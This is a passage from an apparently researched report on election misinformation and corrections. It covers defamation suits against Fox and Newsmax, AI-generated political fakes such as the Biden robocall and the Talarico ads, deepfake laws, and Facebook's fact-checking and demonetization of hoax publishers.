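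The change was narrow and may not have lasted. Fox executives told Bartiromo in December that she could no longer book Powell or Giuliani, and Fox cancelled Dobbs's show in February 2021, the month Smartmatic sued. But in late January, more than a month after the correction, Carlson interviewed Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer and major Fox advertiser who was promoting "new evidence" about voting machines. According to Dominion, Fox Business's management had barred Dobbs's team from hosting Lindell that same day. Newsmax's statement went further than Fox's because it covered both Smartmatic and Dominion. There is no measurement of how often either network aired general claims of a stolen election before and after the corrections, and Trump's campaign kept raising money from such claims.

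Some viewers disliked the corrections and accused Bartiromo of having "sold out", according to Talking Points Memo. Judge Davis cited a later poll in which 61% of Republicans still believed Biden had not won fairly, though he noted that nobody could attribute this directly to Fox's broadcasts.

### What the judge found and what the networks paid

Davis ruled on 31 March 2023 that it was "CRYSTAL clear" that none of the contested statements about Dominion was true. Fox had argued that it accurately reported allegations made by the president's lawyers. Davis rejected this argument because under New York law, which governed the case, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is also responsible for it. Axios' *Dominion gets ruling to take Fox News to trial* (2023) reported that he also barred two common defences for news organisations, one for neutral reports of newsworthy accusations and one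 for opinion. He left a jury to decide whether the responsible people at Fox had known the claims were false, and how much Dominion had lost.

Fox settled with Dominion in April 2023, before the jury heard evidence. The settlement was $787.5 million, according to Straight Arrow's *Smartmatic says Fox News destroyed evidence in $2.7 billion defamation case*. That was almost half of the $1.6 billion Dominion had demanded, and about 74 times the $10.6 million that Fox's lawyers gave as Dominion's operating earnings in a weak year before the election. Fox's parent company reported net income of about $1.25 billion for the financial year that included the settlement, so the payment equalled more than seven months of profit.

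Newsmax settled with Smartmatic for $40 million in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In Dominion's suit, Judge Davis of the Delaware Superior Court denied Newsmax's motion and granted Dominion's in part (*US Dominion, Inc. v. Newsmax Media, Inc*, 2025). Newsmax then agreed to pay Dominion $67 million. The two payments came to more than 60% of Newsmax's 2024 revenue of $171 million, a far heavier burden than Fox's.

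These sums arrived long after the false claims. Dominion's settlement came 29 months after the first broadcast, while Smartmatic's letter produced a correction in eight days. The threat of a lawsuit therefore speeds corrections more than the payment does, although people take the threat seriously only if some plaintiffs eventually win. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1.6 billion has an expected cost of $160 million, which a company can weigh the day a letter arrives.

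Smartmatic's $2.7 billion suit against Fox was still unresolved in 2026. An appeals court had allowed it to proceed, and in December 2025 a New York judge heard arguments on whether it should go to a jury, according to Michigan Public's *Fox News headed for trial, again, over 2020 election fraud claims* (2025). Federal prosecutors had meanwhile added Smartmatic as a defendant in a criminal case. In 2026 an appeals court let Fox gather evidence on whether that prosecution, rather than Fox's broadcasts, had caused Smartmatic to lose business, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fox News granted additional discovery in Smartmatic voting machine case*. Smartmatic calls its prosecution part of a "campaign of retribution", according to Mediaite's *Court Grants Fox News Additional Discovery in Smartmatic Case*. Hoodline reported in May 2026 that the court had not set a trial date.

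Lawsuits have had less effect on individuals. The company formerly called Dominion dropped its suit against Lindell in June 2026, eight months after a former Republican election official bought the company, according to ABC News' *Voting machine company drops $1B defamation suit against Mike Lindell* (2026). Cortright (2026) reported in *Dominion Voting Systems Agrees To Drop $1.3 Billion Defamation Lawsuit* that Lindell does not plan to stop making the claims.

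### Actual malice and the value of not knowing

The jury would have had to decide whether Fox acted with "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. To win a defamation suit, public figures must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant published a falsehood knowing it was false, or with reckless disregard for whether it was; spite is irrelevant to the standard. Reckless disregard means publishing a claim despite having serious doubts about it or being highly aware that it is probably false. The plaintiff must prove that the particular people responsible for the broadcast had this knowledge or reckless disregard, and it is not enough that someone else at the company knew the claim was false.

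This gives a letter much of its force, because an outlet that has read the evidence against a claim will find it harder to say it believed its guest if it airs the claim again. Davis listed refusing to retract a statement while continuing to repeat it, along with a financial motive, among the circumstances that can help to prove actual malice, though neither proves it alone.

The actual malice standard also makes fact-checking risky for newsrooms. Failing to investigate is not, by itself, evidence of actual malice, whereas the Brainroom's fact-check became one of Dominion's best exhibits. Courts do not protect anyone who deliberately avoids the truth, but the plaintiff must prove the avoidance. The standard would usually protect an outlet that aired an AI-made video of a public figure in good faith during the first hours, when most people see it.

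Plaintiffs often fail to prove actual malice. In October 2026 a federal judge cleared Patrick Byrne, the former head of the retailer Overstock, of defaming a Dominion executive in a film about the 2020 election. The case failed on that standard, according to CyberScoop's *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart* (2026).

### Hoaxes that nobody can sue over

A defamation plaintiff must also show that the statement was "of and concerning" them. Dominion met this requirement easily, because every contested statement mentioned it by name. The plaintiff need not be named if the audience can recognise them. The film *2000 Mules* showed a Georgia man, Mark Andrews, and falsely accused him of collecting ballots illegally. He sued in October 2022 and settled with the filmmaker on the eve of trial in August 2026, according to *'2000 Mules' maker settles defamation case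 with Gwinnett man* (Groves, 2026).

A broadcaster that said only that unknown people had stolen the election would have defamed nobody in particular, so the millions of voters who might have believed it could not have sued. The fake Pentagon picture also contained no accusation against anyone, and DoorDash would have had trouble suing over the food-delivery hoax because it named no company. Fox's narrow correction fits this pattern, because the claims about Smartmatic carried a legal risk that the broader story of a stolen election did not. Hoaxers can also avoid defamation liability by leaving out names, and American law mostly shields platforms from suits over what their users post.

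### Statutes that reward a prompt correction

Most US states have retraction statutes, which reduce what a publisher may owe if it corrects a defamatory statement soon after a complaint. In California, a plaintiff must demand a correction within 20 days of learning of the statement, and the publisher then has three weeks to publish one about as prominently as the original. If it does, the plaintiff can recover only provable financial losses, not damages for injured reputation or punitive damages. A model law from 1993, the Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, allows publishers 45 days after the request, and a few states have adopted versions of it.

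This would still leave a lot of money at stake for a company like Dominion, which claimed enormous business losses. The statutes matter more to someone whose main injury is humiliation, since a correction can remove most of the possible award. The outlet then has a strong reason to correct but little reason to hurry, because it gets the same protection on the twentieth day as on the first. By then, most of the people who will see the story have already seen it.

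There appears to be no study of whether these statutes speed up corrections. Because the statutes differ between states, a researcher could do one by comparing how long newspapers take to correct disputed stories before and after a state changes its rules, though many complaints never become public.

### The objection that such suits frighten reporters

Fox said that Smartmatic's claims were "intended to chill First Amendment freedoms" of speech and the press. Its argument is serious, because a president's accusation that a company rigged an election is news even if it is false, and a network that could be ruined for repeating it might avoid the subject. Davis's refusal to recognise a neutral-reporting defence strengthens that worry. Suits are also expensive to defend, and powerful people can use them against accurate journalism. Greenberg (2020), in *How Fox News, Newsmax vote-rigging coverage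 squares with defamation law*, reported that experts considered such lawsuits a useful but slow and costly tool against misinformation.

The actual-malice standard addresses much of this, because an outlet that makes an honest mistake about a public figure is not liable for it. Davis also read the broadcasts in context and found that the hosts had gone beyond reporting an accusation. When Powell and Giuliani described the supposed plot, Bartiromo replied "Right" and "Wow. This is explosive." A reporter who repeats the accusation and also reports what the audits found gives viewers an accurate account.

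Trump's own lawsuits test how well this protection works. A judge dismissed his $10 billion suit against *The Wall Street Journal* and Rupert Murdoch in October 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *Judge dismisses Trump suit against Wall Street Journal, Murdoch over Epstein letter*). But another federal judge has let his case against the BBC go forward (CBS News, *Federal judge denies motion to dismiss Trump's defamation case against the BBC*), and even a defendant that eventually wins has to pay for lawyers. The protection could also weaken. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that might have overturned the actual-malice standard, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to criticise the standard (Techdirt, *actual malice*). Without it, a letter like Smartmatic's would frighten accurate outlets almost as much as inaccurate ones.

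## Politicians who post AI-generated fakes

Fox corrected its claims about Smartmatic when it faced having to pay a large sum. Politicians who post fakes seldom face that risk, and the voters who are best placed to punish them often liked the fake. Some politicians have therefore left a post up after learning it was fake.

### The girl and the puppy after Hurricane Helene

In early October 2024, about a week after Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States and killed more than 200 people, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy spread on X. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* reports that it apparently came from Patriots.win, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters. Futurism dated its first appearance in right-wing online circles to the afternoon of Wednesday 2 October. That evening the conservative columnist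 Buzz Patterson posted it with the words "Our government has failed us again," and the influencer Laura Loomer shared his post.

The first debunking took about a day. On Thursday Olga Robinson, a BBC journalist, pointed out a boat that faded away and a man in the background who seemed to lack a limb. By Friday X users had attached Community Notes to posts of the picture by large accounts (Stiller, 2024, *Viral X Photo Showing A Young Girl Escaping Flood Water Is AI-Generated*). If a post from Wednesday evening got half of its remaining views every six hours, it had about 94% of its views by Thursday evening. Some of the posts reached millions of views (Huo, 2024, *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*).

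Senator Mike Lee of Utah posted the picture with the caption "Caption this photo", then deleted it on Thursday after users told him it was fake. But Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, left her post of it up. "I don’t know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn’t matter," she wrote, calling the picture "emblematic" of what people were going through. Travis (2024), in *Fact Check*, included a screenshot of her post still up on 8 October, five days after she wrote it.

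Kremer had first presented the picture as showing a real child, but in her answer she presented it as a symbol of real suffering. Proof that the picture was AI-generated refutes only the first claim, since the hurricane had certainly made children homeless. 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* observed that some people knew the picture was fake and kept it because it was useful against the Biden administration. In Scientific American's *Why Disasters Like Hurricanes Milton and Helene Unleash So Much Misinformation*, the psychologist Lisa Fazio said that a debunking may correct a belief, but "what debunks can’t do is fix these emotions."

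Studies differ on how much such a correction hurts a politician. Huo describes one in which fact-checks changed how Australians felt about their politicians, and another in which fact-checks of Trump changed Americans' beliefs about the facts but not their views of him. If Kremer's followers resembled the Americans in that study, leaving the picture up did not hurt her standing with them. Deleting it would have meant admitting a mistake to followers who mostly didn't mind.

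### Donations raised on false claims

The best-documented sum that politicians have raised on a false claim predates convincing AI fakes. After the 2020 election, Trump's campaign and the Republican Party sent supporters as many as 25 emails a day asking for money to fight what they falsely called a stolen election. The House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol reported in 2022 that Trump and his allies had raised about $250 million, nearly $100 million of it in the first week after the vote. Many emails asked for donations to an "Official Election Defense Fund", but a campaign employee told the committee she did not believe such a fund existed.

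On 1 December 2020 Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. Republican donors probably had more reason to trust him than almost anyone else who could have corrected the claim. The emails continued for another five weeks, and the last went out about half an hour before rioters broke into the Capitol on 6 January.

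Some of those donors would have given anyway, so the false claims did not bring in the whole $250 million, but the figure gives an idea of how much money was at stake. Dominion's settlement with Fox was more than three times as large, but donors misled by the emails had no defamation claim, and Trump's 2023 federal indictment did not charge him over the fundraising. There seems to be no comparable estimate of donations that followed a particular AI-made fake.

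### The cloned voice of President Biden

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received a robocall in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," the recording said, though people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, later estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000.

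Formella's office announced on Monday that the voice appeared to be artificial and told voters to disregard the message. The White House also said that Biden had not recorded it. The correction took about a day, similar to the Helene picture's. It would count as a failure under the half-life formula, because nearly everyone who would get the call had already got it. But the call could affect turnout only on Tuesday, and the warning came before then. Biden, whose name wasn't on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes. Nobody knows how many voters the call kept at home, or how many heard the warning.

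Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's Democratic rival Dean Phillips, was behind the call. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about it. Kramer had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to clone the voice. In late February he admitted his part and said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI was. He told reporters that for $500 he had got "about $5 million worth of action", meaning news coverage and new rules.

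| Date | Step | Days after the call |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2024 | Attorney general warns voters | 1 |
| 8 February 2024 | Federal regulator rules that laws on robocalls cover AI voices | 18 |
| 21 August 2024 | Lingo Telecom, which carried calls, agrees to pay $1 million | 213 |
| 26 September 2024 | Federal regulator fines Kramer $6 million | 249 |
| 13 June 2025 | Jury acquits Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | 509 |

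None of the penalties sped up the correction. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer for disguising the number he called from, so a hoaxer who sent the same recording from their own number would not have broken that rule. When his trial began, the *Associated Press* could not establish whether he had paid the fine. Kramer argued at trial that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and the jury acquitted him on every count.

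On paper, the $6 million fine was 12,000 times the $500 Kramer said he had spent, but only 20% more than the $5 million he estimated his publicity was worth. The settlement with Lingo may matter more for the next hoax, because the company also agreed to check its customers and their caller IDs more strictly. A phone company can block suspicious calls before anyone answers them, whereas a correction comes after people have heard the hoax.

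### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns and groups openly ran AI fakes as paid advertisements for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, cited in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Most of the money went to television stations, streaming services and online platforms, which earned it whether or not the ads were honest.

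That total doesn't measure hoaxes, because the AI in such ads ranges from a stand-in for stock footage, such as a handshake, to a candidate's likeness (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). But researchers also miss ads in which the AI is hard to spot. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published three counts during the campaign.

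| Count published in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |

More than 70% of the 220 AI-generated videos in the October count did not disclose the AI. About 16 of the 33 ads in the May count carried a disclaimer, compared with about 59 of the 220 in October, so fewer than a quarter of the ads added in between had one. The real share with disclaimers was probably lower still, because the researchers found AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers. The figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) and, for October, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

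In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second ad in which a lifelike AI copy of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, read out the real Talarico's old posts. The copy also praised the posts with remarks that there is no evidence he ever made, such as "I love this one too." The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in a corner in small, mostly faint type, according to Dale in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told Dale that he had missed them on first viewing.

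In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, published six AI ads mocking Talarico, including one that showed him in a dress, singing about transgender children. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that the ads drew about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook and that most were still on the group's X profile on 22 June. In September his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, posted an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a fabricated monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded in his own video, saying, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

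Answering such an ad takes time and money. Rogelberg quotes Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, who worries that candidates will spend their campaigns fighting misinformation instead of presenting their plans. Television stations can do little to help, because federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own ads and, in return, shields them from defamation suits over those ads. A letter like the one Smartmatic sent to Fox would therefore achieve nothing with a station running Paxton's ad. Stations may, however, refuse ads from outside groups.

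There are two defences of these ads. The first, which a source familiar with the Senate committee's thinking gave to Dale, is that "these are Talarico's real words". That is fair for the old posts, which a campaign could always have hired an actor to read. But the source declined to comment on the invented remarks, and Farid argues that even real posts affect viewers differently when a candidate seems to read them aloud. The second defence is that the ads are satire. Hardly anybody would take the singing Talarico for a real recording, though Tuquero points out that the song misstates his position. Talarico has said he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors.

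Campaigns were wary of AI fakes in 2024 because they expected the press and the public to respond badly, according to a November 2025 study that Tuquero cites. In a survey that Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* mentions growing evidence that such ads may backfire, but campaigns have evidently judged otherwise. Dale explains that outrage and news coverage bring an ad's message more attention, and Ridout warns that people may absorb a false claim even when they recognise the video as AI.

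Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale that once one campaign shows that a tactic works, "others adopt it rather than risk a perceived disadvantage." She also thought campaigns were moving towards using AI openly and disclosing it, but the share of ads with disclaimers then fell. Democrats have made AI fakes too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a video of Trump crying in handcuffs, though much of his AI content was plainly satirical.

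### Calling a true recording fake

As fakes become common, politicians can also gain by dismissing real recordings as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had attended, and news photographers and television crews had recorded them. In September 2025 he suggested that a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably AI, although his press office had already treated it as genuine. He also joked that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

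Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the dividend in *The Liar's Dividend*, a paper in the *American Political Science Review*. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's real scandal, and some then saw a made-up response from that politician. In some versions the politician said there was so much misinformation that nobody could know what was true. In others the politician accused opponents of inventing the story, which gave supporters something to rally against. Comparison groups saw no response or, in some experiments, a different one such as an apology.

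Both claims of misinformation raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, among people of different parties. This happened when participants read about the scandal, but the claims had little or no effect when participants watched a video of it. General trust in the media didn't fall, which is some reassurance against Ridout's fear that voters will stop believing anything, though one survey exposes people to much less than months of AI ads would.

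The result for video may not last. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran their experiments before anyone with a laptop could make a convincing video, so participants had good reason to trust what they saw. A lifelike 85-second fake of Talarico gives viewers a reason to doubt real footage. With the liar's dividend, the delay is in proving a real recording genuine rather than in exposing a fake, and the politician gains until someone does so. Proving it is quick for an airport rally with thousands of witnesses but slow for a phone call between two people.

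### Election deepfake laws and free speech

A deepfake is an AI-made recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did. No federal law specifically regulates deepfakes in campaigns. Greenwood counts 30 states that require some form of disclaimer on political ads with AI content, but The Express Tribune (2026) describes the state laws as "largely untested". A Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), would clarify that existing federal bans on falsely speaking for another campaign, or raising money in its name, apply to AI content. The bill would probably cover a cloned voice asking for donations, but it is less clear that it would cover an attack ad that names its sponsor.

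Texas has one of the strictest state laws. Since 2019, making and distributing a deepfake video there within 30 days of an election has been a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, if the maker intends to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. For the 2026 general election, that period began on 4 October, after all of these ads had appeared. The Senate committee's ad came out in March, the Citizens for Sanity ads in June, and Paxton's on 8 September, judging by the number in his post's address. News coverage still linked to Paxton's ad in late October, but it's unclear whether leaving an old post online counts as distributing it. Even a conviction would come long after the vote, and the law does not require anyone to tell viewers that the video was false.

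A 2024 California law would have made large platforms remove deceptive election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the deadline was never tested in a statewide election. An ordinary post with a half-life of six hours goes through 12 half-lives in 72 hours, so removing it then would prevent fewer than one in 4,000 of its views. The deadline would have done much more against paid ads, which keep gaining viewers for as long as the sponsor pays. Removing an ad after three days of a three-week run would prevent about 86% of its showings.

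Mendez also struck down a companion law that let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes. The plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, makes political parodies. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Harris's voice said she was a diversity hire. The California law would have let him keep it up only with a label in type as large as any other text in the video, which would have filled the screen. When Mendez first blocked the law in October 2024, fifteen days after the governor signed it, he wrote that it mostly "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". A Minnesota ban survived an early challenge by Kohls and a state legislator in 2025 because the courts found that it did not threaten Kohls's labelled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to sue.

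Mendez's reasoning follows a long American tradition. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which struck down a ban on lying about military medals, the Supreme Court's lead opinion said that the usual remedy for false speech is true speech. Parody depends on putting words in politicians' mouths, and a state government that can punish false political videos might first target those about its own governor. Kohls had labelled his video a parody. But Elon Musk, X's owner, shared it without that label in a post that drew more than 100 million views, so people who had never heard of Kohls had nothing to tell them it was a parody.

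Answering a lie with true speech works only if the truth reaches people in time, and prosecutions are no faster. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements in 2016, partly because a case might not finish before the election. The law could then leave an accused candidate under suspicion on voting day without giving the victim a ruling. A shorter legal process would help the victim, but it would also give officials less time to tell a lie from a joke.

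## Facebook from the fake-news sites of 2016 to paid AI pictures

A platform can stop paying for a hoax or label it without a court's permission. Facebook started doing both after the 2016 US election. Researchers have since measured how these penalties affected hoaxers' audiences, but they know much less about how quickly corrections came. In January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the US, a few months after expanding its payments for popular posts.

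### The sites that lived on advertising clicks

In 2016 many hoaxers published false stories on their own websites, earned money from Google AdSense ads there, and used Facebook only to bring in readers. Subramanian (2017), in *The Macedonian Teens Who Mastered Fake News*, profiled an 18-year-old he called Boris in Veles, a Macedonian town of 55,000 where people had registered at least 100 pro-Trump sites. Boris copied articles from American websites and posted the links in Facebook groups for Trump supporters, partly through some 200 fake profiles bought for 10 to 50 cents each. Between August and November his two political sites earned him nearly $16,000, about 43 times the country's average monthly salary. Boris estimated that he earned around $15 per 1,000 impressions, which implies a little over a million impressions.

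On 14 November, six days after the election, Google said it would stop placing ads on pages that misrepresented their publisher, content or purpose, according to DW's *Google, Facebook move to clamp down on fake news sites* (2016). Facebook announced a similar rule for its own advertising network the same day. Google cut off Boris's ads ten days later, and he abandoned the sites. A teacher who had trained some of the Veles publishers told Subramanian that Google had also kept money they had earned, and that one young man believed he was owed more than $60,000. Losing past as well as future income can make a hoax unprofitable. But Boris was already thinking about new sites on other subjects.

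Many other publishers kept their income. For BuzzFeed News' *In Spite Of The Crackdown, Fake News Publishers Are Still Earning Money* (2017), reporters visited 107 sites that had published hoaxes and recorded which companies supplied the ads. By then 28 were offline, four redirected to others on the list and one had stopped publishing hoaxes. Ads still ran on 62 of the remaining 74. The reporters also compared the advertising code on 51 sites before and after November 2016 and found that ten had dropped AdSense. Some had moved to smaller networks such as Revcontent and Content.ad, which probably paid less.

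Google's rule also didn't cover sites that called themselves satirical, because they weren't misrepresenting themselves. Google turned off ads on five of the 17 hoax sites where the reporters had found AdSense, and left them on the rest because those sites disclosed that they were satire. Janick Murray-Hall, who ran the hoax site World News Daily Report, learned from the reporters' article to call his stories satire on every page. Afterwards, he said, "we no longer have had any problems with ad networks." His site produced 12 of Facebook's 50 most popular hoaxes of 2017, more than any other publisher. Readers who saw only a headline on Facebook would not have seen the disclosure.

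Ads were still the main income of such sites several years later. Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, combined records of which companies advertised on 5,485 websites between 2019 and 2021 with ratings that classed 1,276 of them as misinformation sites. Advertising supported 74.5% of the misinformation sites. Among each year's 100 most active advertisers, about 80% of those that used automated ad platforms in a given week had ads on a misinformation site that week, compared with 8% of those that did not.

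Most of the managers Ahmad and colleagues surveyed did not know that their ads appeared on misinformation sites, and they had a commercial reason for wanting to avoid it. In an experiment with 4,039 Americans, each participant chose a gift card, and some then learned that the company they had picked advertised on such sites. About 4% of the comparison group switched to another company's card, and the information raised that share by 13 percentage points. The study measured where the money came from and how customers reacted, so it does not show whether cutting off the ads would have made anyone correct a story sooner.

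### How a fact-checker's rating worked

Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016. Users reported stories that looked false, Facebook put them in a queue, and the fact-checkers chose which ones to check. Facebook decided what happened to stories rated false. At first it marked a story "Disputed" only after two fact-checking organisations had rated it false. From December 2017 it required only one such rating, and it replaced the "Disputed" mark with the fact-check itself, shown beside the story as a related article. Researchers had worried that such marks could make unmarked false stories look more credible.

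The labels that Facebook used in later years deterred many readers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, cites Meta's figures that users abandoned 46% of attempts to reshare fact-checked content and that 95% did not click through to see a post labelled false.

Facebook also showed a story less often once a fact-checker had rated it false. A false rating cut a story's future impressions by 80%, according to a 2017 email from a Facebook manager that BuzzFeed News obtained. Pages and websites that repeatedly shared false stories lost reach for everything they posted and could no longer advertise or earn money on Facebook. Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) announced stronger action against individual users who repeatedly shared false stories, and a warning for anyone about to like a page that had done so.

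The same email said that the rating itself typically took "over three days". Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) acknowledged that reviewing a single claim could take hours or even days, and that there were too few fact-checkers to review every potentially false one. Poynter (2018), the journalism institute, reported that for most of the partnership the 80% and the three days were the only figures fact-checkers had on the effect of their work. Both figures came from Facebook, and only the three days measures the programme's speed.

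The delay largely cancelled out the cut in distribution. If a story's views have a half-life of six hours, almost none are still to come after three days, so preventing 80% of those makes no visible difference. To halve a story's total views, the rating would have had to arrive within about four hours, while 62.5% of the views were still to come. Links to hoax sites may well have kept drawing views for longer than the news videos behind the six-hour figure, but CBS News' *Facebook Manager* (2017) reported that most impressions came when a story first appeared.

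Some published fact-checks did not limit a hoax's spread on Facebook. BuzzFeed News' *These Are 50 Of The Biggest Fake News Hits On Facebook* (2017) reported that Snopes's debunkings of World News Daily Report's two biggest hoaxes drew 1,748 shares, reactions and comments, compared with more than 2.3 million for the hoaxes. A Facebook spokesperson said Snopes had not entered some of its checks in the tool Facebook gave its fact-checking partners, so those checks had not reduced the hoaxes' spread.

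A late rating could still help, because Facebook could apply it to copies of the story and it counted against the page that had posted the original. At least 39 other sites copied the most popular hoax of 2017, but the copies drew just under 90,000 engagements in total, compared with 1.3 million for the original. A late rating therefore probably did more by affecting what the hoaxer did next than by limiting copies.

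### What happened to the hoaxers' audience

Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu (2018), in *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media*, collected monthly figures for 570 websites that fact-checkers, journalists and researchers had listed as sources of false stories. Monthly Facebook engagement with these sites (shares, comments and reactions) fell from about 200 million at the end of 2016 to about 70 million in mid-2018. That is still large compared with the 200 to 250 million for the 38 major American news sites in the study.

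Allcott and colleagues compared Facebook with Twitter to check whether Facebook engagement with fake-news sites might have fallen after the election only because people had lost interest in politics. Shares of the same sites on Twitter kept rising. The sites drew about 45 Facebook engagements for every Twitter share around the election, and about 15 by mid-2018. The ratio stayed roughly stable for ordinary news, business and culture sites. It fell even for hoax sites that started after the election, which makes it less likely that the decline came only from old sites dying out.

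The comparison suggests that something Facebook did reduced the hoaxes' reach, but it doesn't show which measure did so. Between December 2016 and June 2018 the company made 12 announcements about false news. These included the labels, a ban on ads from pages that repeatedly shared false stories, and a change in January 2018 that favoured posts by friends and family over all public content. The lists of sites also came partly from Facebook's own fact-checking partners, so they contained the sites Facebook was most likely to know about. Monthly totals can't show whether a correction arrived after three hours or three days.

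Over a shorter period, BuzzFeed News found no improvement among the most successful hoaxes. The 50 biggest of 2017 drew 23.5 million engagements, 9% more than the top 50 of 2016. Both results can be true, because Allcott and colleagues added up everything on a fixed list of sites, while BuzzFeed counted only the biggest hits on a list that changed each year. Of the 167 sites on the 2017 list, 119 were not on the previous one, so known hoax sites could lose most of their audience while a few new ones did well.

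Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions*, studied the penalty for repeat offenders. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger it. The researchers used fact-checkers' records to estimate when each website or group would have had two strikes within 90 days, and compared its engagement during those periods with its engagement at other times. They also found groups whose administrators had publicly posted Facebook's notice of the penalty, and compared these groups' engagement in the 30 days before and after the notice.

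| Who faced the penalty | Median change in engagement per article or post |
|---|---|
| 275 websites with widely shared false articles | −41% |
| 168 other websites, many with small audiences | −47% |
| 138 groups that repeatedly shared false links | −31% |
| Groups that posted Facebook's penalty notice | −16% |

The penalty clearly reduced attention to each post, but the groups changed little about what they posted. Groups that had received the notice went from a median of 14.4 posts a day to 11.9, a difference that could be chance, and about 10% of their links led to unreliable sites both before and after. Total engagement with the penalised groups showed no downward trend during 2021. Total engagement with the websites fell after mid-2020, but it also fell on Twitter, so Facebook's penalty was probably not the cause.

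Pages could also easily keep publishing false posts under the 90-day rule. If fact-checkers rate one false post in ten, a page can publish ten false posts in 90 days and expect only one strike. A group's administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the post, and a page or website could do so by adding a correction. Vincent and colleagues saw this as a loophole and suggested that a removed strike should still count as half of one. But removing strikes was the only part of the programme that rewarded hoaxers for correcting themselves, and it gave a page close to its second strike a reason to do so quickly. Nobody appears to have measured how soon publishers made these corrections after a rating.

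### AI pictures and the pages Meta pays

By 2024 a hoaxer no longer needed a website. Renée DiResta of Stanford and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated pictures. The pages had about 147,000 followers on average, and Facebook also recommended their pictures to people who didn't follow them. One AI-generated picture got 40 million views, making it one of the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Some pages sent readers to websites full of ads, much as Boris had done, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. Many commenters seemed not to realise that the pictures were artificial.

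Many of these pictures make no claim that a fact-checker could test. A picture of a crying child holding a birthday cake is false only in that the child doesn't exist, and it harms nobody in particular. Meta's rules also bar fact-checkers from calling a picture fake merely because it is artificial if it already carries Meta's AI label, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). Meta set up the Board to review its decisions on content. Fact-checkers can still reject a false claim attached to the picture.

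Meta now pays for popular posts itself, at first through separate programmes for videos, short clips and other posts. In August 2024 *404 Media* traced many of the strangest AI pictures to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who were earning bonuses from Meta, and reported that one picture of a train made of leaves had earned $431. That is more than the average monthly salary in Macedonia when Boris was at work. Later that year Meta began merging the programmes into an invitation-only one called Content Monetization. Creators earned more than $2 billion on Facebook in 2024, according to Tubefilter, a trade publication. No public breakdown shows how much of that went to AI pictures or to hoaxes.

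Unlike Google in 2016, Meta runs the payments, the feed and the penalties. A page that loses its bonus can't easily get a similar one from another company for the same Facebook post. Demonetization should therefore work better than it did against the hoax sites, if Meta applies it consistently.

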